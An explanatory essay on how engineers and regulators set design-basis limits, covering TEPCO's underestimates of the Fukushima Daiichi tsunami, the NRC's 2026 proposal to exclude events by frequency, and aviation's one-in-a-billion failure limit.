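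## Fukushima Daiichi: estimating the largest tsunami

The largest pipe in a reactor has a known diameter, so engineers can calculate the worst possible break. Earthquakes and floods have no such limit, so engineers have to estimate how bad the worst one could be, and the plant's protection depends on that estimate. At Fukushima Daiichi, a plant with six boiling-water reactors on Japan's Pacific coast, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) designed for a tsunami of about 3 meters. By 2009 it had raised its estimate to about 6 meters. On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a wave of roughly 14 meters over the site, and the cores of three reactors melted.

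### Two ways to choose a height

The older method takes the worst event on record and adds a margin. The American rule, reproduced in Legal Planet's *Going Beyond the “Design-Basis Event”*, requires designers to start from the most severe natural event reported for the site and its surroundings, then add enough margin to allow for short or inaccurate records.

The margin matters a great deal because written records are usually much too short. A regulator may want protection against an event that happens once in 10,000 years on average, but a 400-year record has only about a 4% chance of containing one. In the 1960s and 1970s, engineers commonly dealt with this by raising the magnitude of the largest recorded earthquake and assuming that it would strike at the closest point to the site, according to *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency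 (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body.

The newer method is to calculate a hazard curve, which gives the yearly frequency with which the water will exceed each height. *Scenario Tsunami Source Modeling and Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Assessment Method* (Sugino, Iwabuchi and Imamura, 2017) describes the steps. The analyst lists the earthquakes that could cause a tsunami, estimates how often each one happens, and simulates how the tsunami would travel to the coast. For any given height, the analyst then adds up the frequencies of all the earthquakes whose tsunamis would exceed it. If one fault sends a wave of more than 6 meters once in 2,000 years and another does so once in 3,000, the site will get one about every 1,200 years. Where experts disagree about an input, the analyst calculates a separate curve for each opinion and weights the results.

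A designer can pick a frequency and read the corresponding wave height off a hazard curve. The curve also covers higher waves, so it can be used in a PRA. But it includes only the earthquakes on the analyst's list.

### From 3 meters to 15.7

The natural ground at Fukushima Daiichi was 30 to 35 meters above the sea. TEPCO dug it down to 10 meters for Units 1 to 4 and 13 meters for Units 5 and 6, mainly because pumping seawater to a lower site costs less. It put the seawater pumps at 4 meters.

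| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height at the site |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Level recorded at a nearby port in 1960 | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | Standard method of Japan's civil engineers | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | Trial calculation from a government earthquake forecast | Up to 15.7 m |
| 2008 | Trial calculation from a model of the 869 Jogan tsunami | 8.7–9.2 m |
| 2009 | Standard method with newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 m |

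The first estimate came from a tsunami that crossed the Pacific after a magnitude 9.5 earthquake in Chile. TEPCO used the water level recorded at a port 50 kilometers from the plant and added no margin for a larger or closer earthquake. That level was still the official design basis in 2011.

In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for simulating tsunamis from earthquakes near Japan. TEPCO ran 145 simulations, varying details such as the position and angle of the fault. But the method used standard earthquake sources based on past earthquakes, and the simulations left out the part of the Japan Trench opposite Fukushima because no large earthquake was on record there. TEPCO estimated the largest tsunami at 5.7 meters and then raised equipment at the seawater pumps.

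Five months later, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published a forecast that contradicted this assumption. According to the forecast, an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 was possible anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima. TEPCO did not calculate how high the resulting tsunami would be at the plant until 2008. The forecast did not specify a detailed earthquake source, so TEPCO used one based on the 1896 Meiji Sanriku earthquake, whose tsunami had reached a height of 38 meters on the coast farther north. TEPCO calculated that the water would reach 8.4 to 10.2 meters at the pumps and 15.7 meters at the southern end of the site, more than 5 meters above the ground there.

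The other trial calculation used geological evidence. The Jogan tsunami of 869 left sand deposits far inland on the plain around Sendai, north of the plant. Researchers concluded in 2001 that tsunamis like it recurred every 800 to 1,100 years, and more than 1,100 years had passed since 869. A model of the Jogan earthquake gave tsunami heights of 8.7 to 9.2 meters at Fukushima Daiichi, enough to flood the pumps but not the main buildings. TEPCO then dug five boreholes along the coast. It found tsunami deposits in the two north of the plant and none in the three south of it, and decided that the model needed more work.

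TEPCO had also tried the probabilistic method. *Development of a Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis in Japan*, which its staff published in 2006, acknowledged that a tsunami could exceed the design height. In a trial analysis, the company estimated the frequency of a wave above 10 meters at the site to be between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ per year. According to the IAEA, TEPCO saw this as a test of the method and did not treat the result as the real frequency.

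TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* describes how the company responded to the two trial calculations. The company asked the civil engineers' society to review the earthquake sources, surveyed the coast for tsunami deposits, and explained its findings to the regulator in March 2011, but it did not protect the plant in the meantime.

The 2008 estimate of 15.7 meters was close to the real height partly by luck. The 2011 earthquake released roughly ten times as much energy as the one TEPCO had assumed. Waves from different parts of the fault also reached Fukushima Daiichi almost together and reinforced each other. The waves did not coincide this way at Fukushima Daini, about 10 kilometers away, and the tsunami there was about 9 meters high. Nobody had modeled this particular event, but a plant protected against a tsunami of the estimated height would have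 been much better prepared for it.

### Thirteen generators and one flood

Fukushima Daiichi had many backups for its power supply. Seven power lines ran to the site, although several shared pylons and six came from the same substation. The site also had 13 emergency diesel generators, at least two for each reactor. The earthquake cut off all outside power, and the 12 generators that were not under maintenance started as designed.

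TEPCO's *Result of the investigation on Tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* reports that the tsunami left water 4 to 5 meters deep around most of the seaward side of the main buildings. Only one generator, at Unit 6, kept working. Six of the others were in the basements of Units 1 to 4, which flooded. Two more were on the ground floor of another building and were air-cooled, so they could have run without the seawater pumps. But flooding disabled their switchboards, which were in the basement, so they could not supply power.

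The flood also ruined most of the switchgear that distributed electricity around the plant, so Units 1 to 5 could not have used outside power normally even if the lines had been restored. The batteries at Units 1, 2 and 4 were in basements too, and they flooded. Unit 3's batteries were slightly higher and kept working until they ran down.

Losing the batteries left the operators without most of their instruments. At Unit 1, it also shut down a cooling system that could otherwise have worked without pumps. The system's valves closed automatically when their control circuit lost power, because the designers had intended a fault in that circuit to seal the containment. The staff directing the emergency response believed the system was still running, and the core melted.

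The designers had met the single-failure criterion. The IAEA concludes that the emergency generators also formally complied with IAEA requirements, but that nobody had adequately evaluated failures with a common cause. Having two generators per reactor protects against one breaking down, but offers little protection against flooding if both are in the same basement, or if one is upstairs but its switchboard is downstairs.

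The plant's PRA had the same gap, because it left out earthquakes, fires and floods. In 2010 it estimated Unit 1's core damage frequency at 3.9×10⁻⁸ per year, or once in about 26 million years. It assumed a 95% chance of restoring outside power within 30 minutes, and that a reactor without power could draw some from its neighbor. These assumptions are reasonable when one reactor has a fault on an ordinary day, but the tsunami made both wrong at once.

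TEPCO had already seen a small version of this failure in 1991, when a corroded pipe leaked seawater into a generator room at Unit 1 at 20 cubic meters an hour. Like the Davis-Besse incident before Three Mile Island, the leak was fairly harmless but exposed the weakness.

### Cliff edges, and a plant on higher ground

In engineering, a cliff-edge effect occurs when a small change in conditions makes the outcome suddenly much worse. At Fukushima Daiichi, for example, a 9-meter tsunami would have submerged the seawater pumps but stayed below the main buildings. One a couple of meters higher could flood the basements and disable the generators, switchgear and batteries together.

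The plant tolerated an underestimate of shaking much better than an underestimate of the tsunami. At Unit 2, the east–west acceleration was about a quarter above the value TEPCO had adopted in 2008, yet the IAEA found no serious earthquake damage to the safety equipment. The structures had been designed conservatively enough to withstand the excess. A 25% margin may be ample in the strength of a wall but may make no difference in a tsunami estimate if the water still floods the site.

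The Onagawa plant, about 120 kilometers to the north, shows how much ground elevation mattered. Its owner, Tohoku Electric Power, initially estimated a tsunami of only 2 to 3 meters, no higher than TEPCO's figure, but built the plant at an elevation of 14.8 meters. It raised the estimate to 9.1 meters in 1987 and 13.6 meters in 2002. The 2011 tsunami reached 13.8 meters, so the main site stayed above the water, and the reactors shut down safely.

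Tohoku Electric had more reason for caution. Onagawa lies on a coast of narrow inlets that amplify tsunamis, in a region with records of very high ones, whereas the coast at Fukushima is straight and its recorded tsunamis were low. Still, Onagawa survived because it was built higher than the original calculation required, and the extra height remained sufficient as the estimate of the largest tsunami rose by more than 10 meters.

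### Was the estimate wrong, or did TEPCO ignore it?

One explanation of the accident is that the deterministic method relied on the largest earthquakes in the historical record. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers acknowledged afterward that TEPCO had used the society's 2002 method and that the society's experts had been unable to estimate the scale of what happened.

But the method could have produced a much higher figure. The IAEA points out that earthquakes had struck Chile in 1960 (magnitude 9.5) and Alaska in 1964 (magnitude 9.2), on the same belt around the Pacific as the Japan Trench. By analogy, an engineer in the 1960s could have assumed a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima. The IAEA thinks that either this assumption or the usual international margin would have given a tsunami close to the 2008 estimate. The larger mistake was to treat a lack of recorded earthquakes as evidence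 that they could not happen.

A hazard curve based on the same belief would also have been wrong. Sugino and Iwabuchi of Japan's nuclear regulator and Imamura of Tohoku University calculated two curves for a point off the Fukushima coast, as of the day before the tsunami. They limited earthquakes in the first curve to about the largest sizes on record, and in the second they let neighboring sections of the fault break together in larger earthquakes.

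| Yearly frequency | Height with recorded sizes | Height with larger earthquakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2 m | 4 m |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3 m | 16 m |
| 10⁻⁵ | 5 m | 25 m |

In their simulation, the 2011 tsunami was 6.9 meters high at that point. On the first curve, a wave that high occurs less than once in a million years, and on the second, roughly once in 1,000 years. The first calculation was even based on the government's view that a tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench, so allowing for the right location was not enough. The comparison benefits from hindsight, because Sugino and colleagues based the second model partly on the 2011 tsunami. But it shows that a probability can be wrong by a factor of 1,000 when analysts leave out the largest earthquakes.

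The other explanation is that TEPCO would have ignored any alarming estimate. According to the IAEA's summary, the company argued in its defense that the civil engineers' method was the accepted standard, that the national disaster council and two prefectures had not adopted the higher forecast, and that the Jogan research was unfinished. All of these points were true, and Japanese scientists generally did not believe that the trench could produce a magnitude 9 earthquake.

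However, Japanese utilities did act on some estimates. TEPCO raised its pump equipment when the industry's accepted method gave an estimate of 5.7 meters, and again when it gave 6.1. At the Tokai Daini plant, farther south, the owner built a higher wall around its seawater pumps after a prefecture published a new tsunami scenario in 2007. The 15.7-meter estimate would have required much more work than these modest changes, and it came from a government forecast that the accepted method did not include.

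The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, which regulated the plant, never formally requested or reviewed TEPCO's tsunami estimates, and it did not expect the plant's full tsunami evaluation until 2016. Japan had no rule requiring owners to reassess all of a site's natural hazards, and the agency reportedly lacked the power to impose new requirements on existing plants. Nobody with authority over TEPCO had to decide whether the plant could safely keep running while the experts disagreed.

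An independent commission appointed by the Diet, Japan's parliament, concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and that people could and should have foreseen and prevented it. The commission also suspected that the earthquake itself had damaged important equipment at Unit 1. The IAEA rejects that suspicion because, according to the records, the generators failed just after the tsunami disabled the seawater pumps. The IAEA is milder in tone about the delay but reaches a similar view, that TEPCO should have taken interim measures while it checked the higher estimates. Okuyama (2026), in *TEPCO and its governance*, also blames management for putting off tsunami protection.

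TEPCO could have taken interim measures before the science was settled, such as waterproofing the battery and switchgear rooms or storing mobile generators on higher ground. Even its own low estimate from 2006, which put the frequency of a wave above 10 meters at 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ per year, gave it a reason to do so. If such a wave would have caused core damage, that frequency was still about 25 to 250 times the core damage frequency in Unit 1's PRA. The IAEA says that the result of a basic tsunami PRA would have exceeded the agency's limit of 10⁻⁴ per year for existing plants. That is less certain, because the Jogan tsunami did not flood the main buildings in TEPCO's model. But any of these numbers would have made flooding the plant's main known risk.

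### The courts and the word "foreseeable"

Japanese courts have also disagreed about how much weight TEPCO should have given the 2002 forecast. In July 2022, the Tokyo District Court ruled for shareholders who had sued former executives. It found the forecast "scientifically credible" and a massive tsunami foreseeable, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). The court ordered four of the executives to pay 13 trillion yen, then about $99 billion, according to The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs*.

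Two rulings in 2025, however, favored TEPCO's former executives. On March 5, the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Ichiro Takekuro and Sakae Muto, two former executive vice presidents charged with criminal negligence. According to The Japan Times (2025), it agreed with the lower courts that the accident was unpredictable. In June, the Tokyo High Court overturned the shareholders' victory. Nuclear Engineering International (2025) reports that the presiding judge called the actual tsunami "not foreseeable." He said that TEPCO should have respected the forecast, but that it was not a sufficient basis for requiring the company to quickly build defenses against a huge tsunami.

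The courts could call the 14-meter tsunami unforeseeable, even though the company had calculated one of 15.7 meters, because they were deciding whether the evidence was strong enough to make particular people legally liable for not acting. A safety regulator can require protection on weaker evidence because it does not have to prove that anyone is guilty. Executives may therefore be not guilty of ignoring a forecast even if the regulator should have acted on it.

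### Portable equipment for an unknown cause

After the accident, an NRC task force criticized how regulators choose design-basis events and recommended more planning for events beyond the design basis. Nourbakhsh notes that the task force kept defense in depth as the main principle but wanted explicit requirements for these events.

The best-known result is FLEX, the American industry's program of "diverse and flexible coping strategies." In March 2012, the NRC ordered plants to prepare for losing all their alternating-current power and normal access to cooling water, whatever the cause. Owners bought portable pumps, generators, hoses and cables, and the industry set up two national centers, in Memphis and Phoenix, that can send more. A plant relies first on installed equipment, such as batteries and steam-driven pumps, then on the portable equipment on site, and finally on help from outside.

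This approach avoids part of the estimation problem, because a portable pump can cool a reactor after a flood, an earthquake or an event that no analyst listed. But at Fukushima, the flood had damaged most of the electrical panels to which workers might have connected mobile generators. Fire engines could not push enough water into the reactors until operators lowered the pressure, and they needed battery power and compressed air to open the valves. Portable equipment therefore works only if a plant has protected connection points, people who have practiced using them, and enough time.

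The equipment must also survive the event. In 2019 the NRC turned its order into a permanent rule, 10 CFR 50.155. Owners had been recalculating their earthquake and flood hazards with current methods since 2012, and at many sites the new estimates were higher than those in the original design. The staff's draft rule would have required owners to account for the new estimates when protecting the portable equipment, but the commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement. The majority preferred to deal with the new estimates plant by plant, and many owners had already used them voluntarily. Commissioner Jeff Baran dissented, arguing that plants should prepare for hazards as scientists now understand them rather than rely on estimates made decades earlier.

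The final rule requires reasonable protection against natural events as severe as those in the plant's design basis. Fukushima Daiichi illustrates Baran's objection. The plant's official design-basis tsunami height was still 3.1 meters in 2011, so the same standard would have allowed TEPCO to store its emergency pumps beside the seawater pumps, 4 meters above the sea.

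## When an accident is too unlikely to count

Owners of American nuclear plants must protect their portable emergency pumps against a flood as severe as the one in the plant's design basis, but not against a worse one. Every list of design accidents has a limit like this, because engineers can always imagine something worse. Regulators first set the limit by judgment and dismissed the accidents beyond it as not credible. Later they tried to set it with a cut-off frequency, so that nobody has to analyze events rarer than that.

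### Class 9 accidents

The National Environmental Policy Act, a 1970 law, required federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of projects they approved. The Atomic Energy Commission wrote environmental statements for new reactors but left out the most severe accidents, which it called "Class 9". According to Wellock, it judged the probability of such an accident to be 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million, and therefore did not consider one credible.

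This was the top of the range of estimates that the agency's own staff had dismissed as useless a few years earlier. The Environmental Protection Agency, also new in 1970, pressed the AEC to justify the exclusion with more than judgment. In 1971 a federal appeals court ordered the AEC to consider a broader range of hazards in its statements. This pressure was one reason for the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the probability of a core melt at about 5,000 times the AEC's figure for Class 9. Most of those melts would have harmed few people, but the study put even the probability of accidents with ten or more early deaths at about 30 times the AEC's figure.

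Excluding an accident also removes the reason to study it. In the late 1960s, the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, argued that research into extreme accidents was unnecessary because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur."

### One in 400 trillion

The AEC's staff first wrote down a number for the boundary during a dispute about reactors that fail to shut down. Routine disturbances, such as a loss of feedwater, happen about once a year at a typical plant. The control rods should then drop into the core and stop the chain reaction, a step engineers call a scram. If they don't, the reactor may keep producing far more heat than the backup cooling can remove. The industry calls this accident an anticipated transient without scram.

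In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, warned that a reactor's emergency shutdown, or scram, was much more likely to fail during a disturbance than people thought. He estimated that it fails about once in 1,000 demands. With one disturbance per reactor each year, a fleet of 1,000 reactors would have about one such accident a year. Epler also argued that the industry, by doing nothing to limit the effects of a meltdown, had put "the entire burden of protecting the public" on the shutdown system.

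GE put the probability at less than one in 400 trillion, and all four American reactor manufacturers maintained that the accident was not credible. The AEC's staff used one in 1,000 as the probability that a scram would fail, about 400 billion times GE's figure. Stephen Hanauer, the agency's technical adviser, called GE's estimate "nonsense" and told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities." Other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave estimates between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

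The gap came mainly from how the two sides treated common-cause failures. A number as small as GE's almost has to come from multiplying the failure probabilities of many parts as if they were independent. In an invented example, five duplicate parts that each fail once in 1,000 demands would, if independent, all fail together once in 1,000 trillion demands. If a manufacturing defect or an electrical fire disables all five once in 10,000 demands, the true probability is 100 billion times higher. Epler's estimate included causes of this kind, and the disabled relays at the West German reactor had shown that they occur in practice.

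During the debate, the staff set an informal goal of no more than one major accident in a million reactor-years. Any single scenario, such as a failed shutdown, a broken pipe or a tornado, should be ten times rarer, at 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year. Assuming one disturbance a year, the staff's estimate of how often shutdown (scram) would fail was 10,000 times this limit, while GE's was below it by a factor of about 40 million. The two sides disagreed about how often shutdown would fail rather than what frequency was acceptable, so the goal could not settle the dispute.

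Operating experience could not quickly show whether an accident was that unlikely either. Showing with 95% confidence that an accident happens less than once in 10 million reactor-years would take about 30 million reactor-years without one, roughly 1,500 times the world's total so far. Setting each scenario's limit at one-tenth of the overall goal was also arbitrary. Ten important scenarios at that limit would add up to the goal, but with 100, a plant could meet every individual limit and still exceed the goal by a factor of ten.

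The dispute lasted about 15 years. The NRC eventually issued a separate rule that required plants to reduce the risk from failed shutdowns but did not make the accident part of the design basis. The NRC dealt with the loss of all alternating-current power in much the same way.

### The proposal of July 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" to focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks." The agency included such thresholds in its July 2026 proposal, along with 16 other sets of changes. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" (NRC, 2026). The agency expects the whole package to save itself and the industry $1.86 billion, before discounting.

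The older licensing rules use the term "design basis events" to decide which equipment needs the strictest treatment, but give no general criteria for choosing the events. In practice, applicants have used a standard list for large water-cooled reactors, and parts of it make little sense for other designs. The NRC would add definitions to the rules and put the numbers in a guide, whose draft is called DG-1454. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards describes three classes in the draft:

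| Frequency of initiating event, per reactor-year | Class | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ or more | Design-basis | Conservative methods, to show that the safety-related equipment can cope |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ | Beyond-design-basis | Realistic methods, which may count on ordinary equipment that the event leaves working |
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Not credible | None, unless another rule requires it |

For events in the middle class, applicants must also show that the plant has enough defense in depth and safety margin, and must look for cliff-edge effects. The definitions would become mandatory for applications under the older rules 180 days after the final rule takes effect, and would be optional for existing plants. Because the numbers are in a guide, an applicant could argue for different ones without requesting an exemption.

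The thresholds apply to the initiating event, not to the whole accident sequence. The NRC chose this because estimating the frequency of sequences would usually require a full risk assessment, which the older rules do not demand. (Applicants who want to start with one can use Part 53.) But in accidents like a failed shutdown, the initiating event is a routine disturbance, too common to exclude, and the danger comes from a second failure, whose probability the thresholds do not account for. The NRC therefore keeps its separate rules for failed shutdowns and total power loss, however rare an applicant thinks they are.

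The proposal is not yet in force. Public comments closed on August 31, the date of *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026), which eleven states submitted. Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) gave December as the expected date of the final rule, but Nieh said in Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* that the commissioners would review it "around the end of this year or perhaps early next year." The NRC had apparently not issued the final rule by early December.

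### When the upper bound decides

Under the draft guide, an event's class depends on the upper 95% confidence bound on its frequency rather than the best estimate. An example with invented data shows how much this matters.

Suppose that a certain kind of heat exchanger has ruptured once in 20,000 reactor-years. The best estimate of the frequency is

1 ÷ 20,000 = 5×10⁻⁵ per reactor-year.

This is half the design-basis threshold, so on the best estimate a rupture would be a beyond-design-basis event. But one rupture is very little evidence. The true frequency could be considerably higher, and the operators could have been lucky. The upper bound is the frequency at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing so few ruptures. For one rupture, that is the frequency at which operators should have expected 4.74 of them:

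4.74 ÷ 20,000 = 2.4×10⁻⁴ per reactor-year.

This is above 10⁻⁴, so the rupture is a design-basis event. The applicant must analyze it with conservative methods and show that the safety-related equipment can handle it.

Now suppose that the same heat exchanger has ruptured ten times in 200,000 reactor-years. The best estimate is still 5×10⁻⁵, but the upper bound falls to

16.96 ÷ 200,000 = 8.5×10⁻⁵ per reactor-year.

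The heat exchanger rupture becomes a beyond-design-basis event, even though the heat exchanger is no safer. This feature of the rule is sensible because an applicant who knows little about an event has to prepare for it more thoroughly, and so has a reason to collect better data.

The method works much less well at the lower threshold. If an event has never happened, about 30,000 reactor-years of operation bring the upper bound on its frequency down to 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, but reaching 10⁻⁶ takes about 3 million. The world's water-cooled reactors have not yet accumulated even 30,000 reactor-years, and a new design starts with none. An applicant who wants to exclude an event as not credible must therefore rely on calculations, records of individual parts or knowledge of materials. These can be good evidence, but calling them "data-backed" makes them sound more like a count of past events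 than they are.

An applicant can also lower an event's calculated frequency by splitting it into several events. If any of ten similar pipes could cause the same leak, and the total frequency is 5×10⁻⁶, the leak belongs in the middle class. But if the applicant treats it as ten separate events at 5×10⁻⁷ each, every one is too infrequent to be included in the analysis. The draft guide includes methods for grouping events, and reviewers will have to check how applicants use them.

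### Siting by the dose if nothing works

For choosing sites, the NRC proposes a test in which the applicant assumes that a severe external event has caused widespread failure of the plant's equipment, regardless of how likely such an event is. The applicant then calculates the "unmitigated" radiation dose at the edge of the exclusion area, the land around the reactor where the owner controls access. In this calculation, only the physical and chemical properties of the radioactive material may limit the release.

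If the dose is below 25 rem, the reactor is in Tier 1 and its owner can follow less detailed siting rules. Above 25 rem, it is in Tier 2 and must meet requirements like those for large reactors today. A dose of 25 rem is about 350 times the highest that Kemeny's commission estimated for any member of the public at Three Mile Island. A very small reactor might qualify for Tier 1 because it contains little radioactive material, and a somewhat larger one might qualify by having a wider exclusion area. Under the draft guidance, the dose also determines how strong an earthquake the plant's structures must withstand.

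This resembles the AEC's 1950s calculations, which assumed that all safety systems had failed. It prevents an applicant from passing by claiming that the accident is very improbable, but somebody still has to decide which physical processes to include. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards points out that the draft covers overheating after a loss of cooling but is unclear about a surge in the chain reaction with no scram. In some very small reactors, such a surge could do much more harm than a loss of cooling. More than 50 years after Epler's warning, the committee is again asking whether applicants must count a failure to shut down.

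The committee also worries about how the public will react to these numbers. A company that has called its reactor extremely safe may have to publish a large dose estimate from a deliberately unrealistic calculation.

### Changes that owners approve themselves

The NRC would also use very small frequencies to decide what it needs to review. Under 10 CFR 50.59, a plant owner can make many changes without asking the agency, but not one that causes more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of an accident or equipment malfunction. When the commissioners rewrote this rule in 1999, they did not let owners use PRA to show that an increase was minimal.

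The proposal would allow it if the change added less than 5×10⁻⁷ per reactor-year to the core damage frequency and less than 5×10⁻⁸ to the large early release frequency. The plant's total frequencies would also have to stay below 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵, respectively, and the owner would have to maintain defense in depth and safety margins. The 2×10⁻⁶ increase in the earlier diesel generator example would be four times the limit for core damage frequency.

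These limits are stricter than those in Regulatory Guide 1.174, which is reasonable because the NRC would not review the change beforehand. Even so, a plant with a core damage frequency of 3×10⁻⁵ could make about 140 changes just under the limit before that frequency reached 10⁻⁴.

The committee is more concerned about the parts of the test that aren't numerical. The draft tells owners to document how they have maintained defense in depth and safety margins, but gives them little help in deciding whether they have. When an owner applies under Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC's staff check that judgment. The committee recommends that the staff audit early cases in which owners approve their own changes, and revise the guidance if necessary.

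### A cut-off is only as good as the estimate under it

A cut-off frequency does not correct a bad estimate. If the AEC had accepted GE's figure, any of these thresholds would have excluded failed shutdowns. The same can happen with natural hazards. Sugino and colleagues calculated two hazard curves for Fukushima, and the 2011 tsunami would have been classed as not credible under one and as a design-basis event under the other.

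Using the upper bound helps only with uncertainty that analysts have recognized. Raising GE's estimate by a factor of 1,000 to allow for poor data on individual parts would still have left it at about one in 400 billion. The mistake was to assume independence, and a confidence interval calculated under that assumption does not reveal it. A cut-off can make the mistake harder to find, because nobody has to work out what an event below it would do.

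The best reply is that regulators must draw a boundary somewhere, and that calling an accident "not credible" also involves an estimate. An explicit number at least gives critics something to check. Hanauer could attack GE's figure because the company had written it down. The NRC also keeps some protections that do not depend on the frequency of particular events. Applicants must still calculate the effects of a large release of fission products, and the separate rules for failed shutdowns and total power loss remain.

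This reply is fairly convincing for large water-cooled reactors, where operating experience has already exposed several of the dangerous combinations, but it is weaker for new designs. The committee notes that the separate rules reflect the weaknesses of water-cooled plants, so a reactor with a different coolant might have an equally dangerous combination of failures that no rule covers. The committee's request for a separate assessment of defense in depth in such designs is therefore probably the most important in its letter.

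The committee considers the three classes workable overall but also suggests limits on the consequences of events within each class. Classifying events by frequency alone treats a small leak and a large release alike if they are equally rare. Applicants would not have to analyze ten different events with frequencies just below 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, even if each led directly to a large early release. Together, those events would add almost 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, which is the NRC's usual limit for such releases from all causes.

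The committee also warned that such a broad and hurried set of changes could contain contradictions, and asked the staff to look for gaps before making the changes final. It may have fewer chances to give such warnings in future. In November, the NRC announced a rule that narrows the committee's reviews to novel and safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee will still review first-of-a-kind designs, so it could still challenge the frequency estimates that are based on the least experience.

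## Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation's best-known safety limit is that a catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable, which the FAA puts at about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody set this limit by counting failures. An applicant has to analyze the failure to show that it meets the limit. The NRC's draft guidance instead uses a very small frequency, though larger than aviation's, to decide which accidents an applicant can leave out of the analysis.

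### From automatic landing to Concorde

Before the 1950s, airliners had fairly simple, self-contained systems, and regulators could give designers specific instructions. One early code required guards on chain sprockets to keep the chain from jamming. In *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments*, Vincent (2021) explains that regulators found such instructions too constraining in the early 1960s, when manufacturers developed automatic landing. The new equipment depended on many other systems, and its safety was not obvious. Regulators began to specify a level of safety instead and left designers to show by analysis and tests that they had reached it.

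Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France built together, had even more complex systems. The FAA describes how British regulators derived a limit for them:

1. Severe accidents from all causes happened about once per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. The airplane's systems caused roughly 10% of them, so the limit for all system failures together should be 10⁻⁷.
3. An airliner has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and each gets an equal share of the total.

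10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The Concorde standard used only the first two steps, limiting the total without setting a number for an individual catastrophic failure condition. But regulators found it impractical to analyze every hazard and add up the results, so Britain's general airworthiness requirements used the equal shares. The FAA adopted the limit in a September 1982 circular and has not changed it since.

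Only the accident rate and the 10% attributed to systems come from experience, and both are rough. Vincent starts from about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s, which gives 4×10⁻⁷ per hour for systems. He still arrives at 10⁻⁷ because regulators wanted to improve on the record, so the total is a policy choice. The 100 failure conditions and the equal shares are conventions that save work. If an airliner had 300 catastrophic failure conditions, all at the limit, its systems would cause three accidents in 10 million hours instead of one.

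Officially, a failure is "extremely improbable" if it is not expected to occur during the entire life of all airplanes of a type. Suppose a manufacturer builds 2,000 airplanes and each flies 50,000 hours, or 100 million hours in total. A failure condition exactly at the limit then has about a 10% chance of occurring, which fits the definition reasonably well. But a hundred such conditions would cause about ten accidents in the same fleet.

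The FAA replies that its numbers are not accident-rate goals or expectations. It keeps them because airplanes designed with both the numbers and the non-numerical rules have had an acceptable safety record. That record is a good defense of the whole method, but it does not show that 10⁻⁹ is better than, say, 10⁻⁸. The FAA also does not accept a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ as sufficient if experience shows that the failure can happen.

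### From minor to catastrophic

The FAA sets looser limits for less serious failure conditions:

| Class | Typical effect | How often it may happen | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | Once or more in each airplane's life | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | Several times across a number of airplanes | 10⁻⁵ |
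| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, an overloaded crew, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | A few times across all airplanes of the type | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | Never, as far as anyone expects | 10⁻⁹ |

Failures with no effect on safety, such as a broken entertainment screen, have no probability limit, and applicants don't have to calculate probabilities for minor failures. The limits are approximate because data on component failures are imprecise. For hazardous and catastrophic failures, the FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit.

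Classifying a failure as "catastrophic" rather than "hazardous" makes the limit 100 times stricter, and the choice involves some judgment. Canada's regulator wanted to count any death as catastrophic. The FAA refused because this would have departed from long-standing practice and from the European definition. It also dropped a note that defined a "small number" of deaths as one, after manufacturers called it too restrictive. Applicants have interpreted "small number" differently depending on the size of the airplane and the fleet, and the FAA will continue to accept this.

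### The steps of an assessment

An applicant begins with a functional hazard assessment. Analysts list what the airplane and each of its systems do, and work out what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. Losing one cockpit screen may be minor, but false information on every screen while flying in cloud could be catastrophic. Analysts can judge this before they know how the system will be built. The severity of each failure condition determines its probability limit and how rigorously the company must develop any software involved.

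For the serious failure conditions, analysts usually draw fault trees, as in a nuclear PRA, working down from the failure to its causes. They also do a failure modes and effects analysis, listing the ways each part can fail and tracing the effects of each failure up to the airplane. This can reveal a cause that nobody thought to put in the fault tree.

Modern circuits have too many components for analysts to do this exhaustively, so they often analyze whole functions instead and compensate with pessimistic assumptions, for example that every failure of a unit would cause the failure condition in question. Analysts also tend to identify only the most common ways a part can fail. The FAA's example is an intermittent short circuit that defeats the monitor meant to detect it, which such an analysis could easily miss.

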